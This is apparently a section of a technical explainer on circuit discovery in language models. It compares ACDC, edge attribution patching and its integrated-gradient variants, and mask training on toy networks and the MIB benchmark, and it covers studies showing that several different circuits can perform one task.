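| A to B | 1 | 3 | 11 | Keep |
| x to B | 4 | 3 | 8 | Keep |
| x to A | 1 | 3 | 11 | Keep |

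The circuit has four edges and outputs 9. With τ = 6, ACDC also removes the edge from x to B, which lowers the output from 9 to 4, and then the edge from x to A, which lowers it from 4 to 0. The remaining "circuit" has no connection to the input, but ACDC accepts both removals because each one lowers the output by less than 6 and the threshold doesn't limit the total loss.

ACDC's best-known result is its circuit for the task with years, which has 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit includes all five types of component in their account. But Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out about three-quarters of them. The run also used the task's own metric, which had the lower AUC in the earlier comparison.

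The threshold τ strongly affects the circuit's size. For the docstring task, in a small model with 1,377 edges, τ = 0.005 gave a circuit of 258 edges with a KL divergence of 0.33, and τ = 0.095 gave one of 34 edges with a divergence of 1.2. The manual circuit has 37 edges and a divergence of 1.1, so ACDC roughly reproduces it at the higher threshold and finds a circuit seven times larger at the lower one. The order of the tests can matter too. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested each layer's heads in increasing order.

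### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Mueller and colleagues credit to Nanda and to Syed and colleagues, estimates the effects of all edges from a fixed number of runs. The score of the edge from source s to reader r is

EAP(s→r) = (s* − s)ᵀ g

where s is the source's clean output, s* is its corrupted output, and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the reader's input on the clean run. This applies to edges the simple gradient estimate that Marks and colleagues used for features.

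In the toy network, the edge from A to B would carry 0 instead of 2. The gradient at B is 6, so EAP estimates the edge's effect as −2 × 6 = −12, but the true effect is −8. EAP correctly estimates the effect of the edge from B to the output as −9. It therefore ranks the edge from A to B first, although that edge has the smaller true effect.

Averaging the gradient over several steps, as Marks and colleagues also did, reduces the error. For edges, the method is called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

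EAP-IG(s→r) = (s* − s)ᵀ × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_Z) / Z

where Z is the number of steps. Mueller and colleagues used five. There are two main versions, and they can give different scores. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so its cost grows with the number of layers. On the toy network, A goes from 2 to 0 while x stays at 1. B's input falls from 3 to 1, the gradient averages 4, and the score is −8, the true effect.

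EAP-IG-inputs moves the model's input from clean to corrupted and recomputes the activations that depend on it. As x goes from 1 to 0, B's input falls from 3 to 0, and the gradient averages 3. The edge from A to B scores −6 and the edge from x to B scores −3. Neither score matches the effect of patching that edge alone (−8 and −5), but they sum to −9, the change in B when both edges carry corrupted values. This version therefore divides the joint effect among the edges, whereas the other estimates each edge's separate effect. In a real model, the sums are only approximate, because the sources' outputs don't change linearly with the input.

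After scoring every edge, the researcher chooses a circuit by taking the highest-scoring edges or by running a greedy search. A third family of methods gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1 instead of a separate score, and trains all the mask values together so that the circuit behaves like the full model and uses few edges.

### Nodes and edges on the same benchmark

MIB lets researchers compare these methods on the same models and prompts. It uses two scores, introduced earlier as areas on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size. The best integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0, while a higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better. The table compares EAP-IG-inputs with NAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to nodes. The CMD scores come from Mueller and colleagues and the CPR scores from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. ARC Easy is a set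 of grade-school science questions.

| Model and task | CMD, edges | CMD, nodes | CPR, edges | CPR, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.04 | 0.26 | 3.20 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 0.01 | 0.19 | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.29 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
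| Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ARC Easy | 0.11 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 0.26 |

Random circuits have CMD scores of about 0.7, so the node circuits for ARC Easy are barely better than chance. Edge circuits do better than node circuits in every row on CMD and in all but two on CPR.

Much of this gap comes from how MIB measures size, which counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small counts as 409 edges, too many for a circuit limited to 1% of the graph. The comparison therefore shows that edges describe a behaviour more compactly, not that node methods are worse at finding the right heads.

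The CMD and CPR scores in the same row can't come from the same circuits. A CPR of 1.85 means faithfulness averages 1.85 over all sizes, so its average distance from 1 is at least 0.85, but the CMD for that row, which measures this distance, is 0.03. The evaluation presumably ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which leaves out edges that work against the right answer, and by the absolute value of their scores for CMD. A single set of edge scores thus produces different circuits for different goals.

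In the shared task, three teams submitted eight methods, and no method was best everywhere. One team raised the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43 by averaging the scores of four existing methods. Another team found that some edges' scores change sign between samples of the data, and discarded the unstable ones. This matched or slightly improved on the best CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen, but did worse on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. The third team scored whole paths and got a CMD for IOI of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen.

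Patching every edge exactly, without gradients, does not reliably give better results than the methods that approximate it. It had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 in Qwen, where plain EAP had 0.15. On MIB's test model with a known circuit, it ranked the edges worse than random scores did (an AUC of 0.28, compared with 0.44). Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples for this slow method. They also give a more fundamental reason, that the effect of removing one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many.

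### AND, OR and backup

Two edges into the same reader can interact, as the earlier calculation with the toy network showed. The extreme cases are logic gates. Suppose a reader receives a and b, both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and computes one of these functions:

OR = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

AND = max(0, a + b − 1)

| Gate | Clean | a corrupted | b corrupted | Both corrupted |
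|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the OR gate, corrupting either edge alone changes nothing, so both score 0. A search that drops every edge with a score of 0 would drop both, and the output would fall to 0. EAP fails in the same way because the gradient at a = b = 1 is 0. EAP-IG-inputs can succeed because, if a and b fall from 1 to 0 together, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. Each edge then scores −0.5, and the scores add up to the joint effect of −1. The activations version would still give 0 if a and b came from different layers, because it would move only one at a time.

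When two edges feed an OR gate, ACDC finds exactly one of them. It removes the first edge it tests, because removing it changes nothing, and must then keep the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. HISP, the gradient method in their comparison, found neither head. The order of the tests determines which edge ACDC keeps, so it can return two different circuits from the same graph. Both are perfectly faithful, and a circuit with both edges would be faithful too.

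The AND gate is easier to detect, although its two scores of −1 add up to twice the joint effect. Which gate is easier to detect depends on the direction of patching. If the researcher starts from the corrupted run and restores clean values, restoring one edge is enough to recover the OR gate's output but doesn't change the AND gate's, so the search misses the AND gate.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the OR case as overdetermination, a known problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. If two causes are each sufficient, neither meets that definition. Mueller also warns that dependence isn't always transitive. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder isn't the reason the hiker survives.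 Similarly, changing one component can affect a second, and changing the second can affect the output, even though changing the first has no effect on the output.

A search that keeps only what changes the output can miss a circuit's early stages. Mueller looked at a circuit of learned features in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists, in which an important feature in layer 3 had no incoming edges. He repeated the search with the same model and types of node, but used that feature's activation as the metric. The new graph contained earlier features leading to the layer 3 feature, which represented particular numbers in the first layer, number sequences in the next, and increasing sequences after that. Doing this for every feature would soon make the graph too large to read.

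Backup components cause a different problem, because they don't contribute until something else is removed. Suppose component P outputs x, component Q outputs x − P, and the network outputs P + Q. On the clean input x = 1, P is 1 and Q is 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher sets P to 0 everywhere, Q rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. If the researcher patches only the edge from P to the output, Q still receives the clean P and stays at 0, so the output falls to 0. Node patching therefore suggests that P has no effect on the output, while edge patching suggests that P produces all of it. The edge result better describes the ordinary run, but it wouldn't predict what happens when someone deletes P from the model.

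McGrath and colleagues also found compensation when they compared total and direct effects. Removing a layer should usually lower the answer's logit by at least as much as the layer directly contributes to it, since the removal can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout does not explain the redundancy.

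### Learning what circuits look like

Mask training considers many edges at once, so it can in principle handle interactions between them. In MIB's results, it was competitive with the gradient methods but no better overall. Tan and colleagues instead train a graph neural network on models whose circuits are already known. The network passes information between neighbouring parts of a graph, so its score for one edge can depend on other edges that meet it.

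They trained it on InterpBench models and some others. They used 25 combinations of model and task to choose among 46 designs, and 16 other combinations to test the chosen design. It ranked the edges of the test circuits with a median AUC of 0.946. When they removed the links through which edges exchange information and kept everything else, the median fell to 0.926. Information from neighbouring edges therefore helped a little, but most of the accuracy came from features of the individual edges.

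Once trained, the network can score a new model without a new search. But in the same study, Tan and colleagues also tested a second method, which they fit to each model separately, and it had a median of 0.950. They describe the results as preliminary and limit their conclusions to artificial models of this kind. The network also needs correct circuits to learn from, which nobody has for ordinary language models.

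### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

The AUC scores above rest on the assumption that each task has one correct circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025 on toy models small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that several circuits could meet the usual criteria at the same time, as could several interpretations and several alignments with an algorithm. The OR gate shows how this can happen with only two edges.

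Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask to find one circuit for the IOI task, then trained another with an added penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the first circuit

where |E| is the number of edges in the graph and σ(l_e) is the probability that the new mask keeps edge e. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both preferred the right name on every prompt. They had 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

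When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure to get 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that no edge is indispensable for the task and that a search finds one valid mechanism among many. They distinguish this from backup heads because they think the alternatives coexist in the model's normal operation.

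The evidence for that last step is weaker. Chen and colleagues set every edge outside the circuit to zero and count a prompt as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%. Because mask training selects from thousands of edges, it may produce a subnetwork that passes this test even though the intact model works differently. Conmy and colleagues found signs of this risk when they scrambled a model's weights so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences. Subnetwork Probing, which also trains a mask, could still improve its score on the scrambled model when zeros replaced the removed activations. Chen and colleagues report that other search methods also give circuits with little overlap, so mask training can't fully explain the differences between circuits.

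The paper's own test of removing a circuit is also hard to reconcile with the two circuits being independent mechanisms. Without the first circuit's 1,158 edges, the model scored 46.2%, no better than guessing, even though the remaining graph still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are important, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off.

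### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives another interpretation, that the different circuits perform the same computation. The task is to copy from a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model predicts D. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often tokens occur in the training data and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

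The circuits for different token-frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. Much of this variation came from the search, since even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits. The edges found for one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the behaviour intact. The differences between the circuits are therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare words in its own way.

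To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models where ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The negative result for token frequency still has limits. The tests could not reliably detect an accuracy advantage smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and they didn't separate token positions or features within a component.

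Some of these patterns were visible only because the researchers kept exactly the edges that ACDC had selected. A more lenient test keeps all the outgoing edges of every node that has at least one selected edge. The three-edge toy circuit from earlier (x to A to B to the output) outputs 4. Under the lenient test, x, A and B keep all their outgoing edges, which make up all six edges in the network, and the output is 12. In the Pythia models, this test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two very different circuits can both look perfect under it because it restores most of the graph.

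Both studies conclude that a search finds only one of several possible circuits, but they disagree about how much those circuits have in common. Chen and colleagues found a shrinking set of common edges, while the Pythia study found a common core that accounts for nearly all of the circuits' performance. The study designs partly explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues penalised every edge that an earlier circuit had used, which pushes the search away from any core, whereas the Pythia researchers repeated an ordinary search. The model may rely mainly on the core, with other subgraphs able to do the task when a search is forced to avoid it. The Pythia study has better evidence for the claim that the intact model uses one mechanism, because it tested what the circuits do as well as which edges they contain.

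Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms, and one circuit can contain several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entity binding requires the model to remember which object is in which box. All the circuits had 5% of the model's edges.

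| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found with mixed prompts works on both addition and entity binding, but it combines two circuits. Of its edges, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A researcher could not tell from its faithfulness scores that it contains two mechanisms.

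Even within a task, a circuit found on one variant can fail on another. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example IOI prompts with two or three people, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across 136 pairs in three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest sign of separate mechanisms, because when a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other.

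Shared edges were a poor guide to whether transfer would work. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.45 for those that failed in both. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their edge scores, then finding a circuit for each group, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test. A transfer test is useful for testing them, but their estimate of random variation comes from resampling the test prompts and leaves out the variation from rerunning the search. The Pythia study found that variation to be large in the edges but not in what the circuits do.

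### Components and neurons give opposite answers

The studies above vary the prompts or the search, but Li and Subramani also varied the graph's nodes. They used attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes in one analysis and individual MLP neurons in another. For six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, they found a circuit for each example by keeping the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appear in the circuits for at least half the examples.

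With heads and MLP blocks as nodes and scores from EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example. With neurons as nodes, it covered 3.9%. Depending on the graph, someone would conclude that a model solves every example of a task with the same parts or with almost entirely different ones.

The results reversed when Li and Subramani compared circuits across tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. These circuits were consistent largely because they contained the same MLP blocks whatever the task. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage to it than removing another task's.

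Both results arise because a whole MLP block contains thousands of neurons that can serve different tasks. The difference in coverage is partly due to a model having several hundred times more neurons than components, so the same 10% leaves far more ways for two examples to differ. This objection applies less to the comparison between tasks, because that comparison measures damage to the model's performance.

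The choice of search method had a similarly large effect. Li and Subramani repeated everything with RelP, the method based on a linear version of the model. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In these models, switching methods changed the circuit more than switching tasks did.
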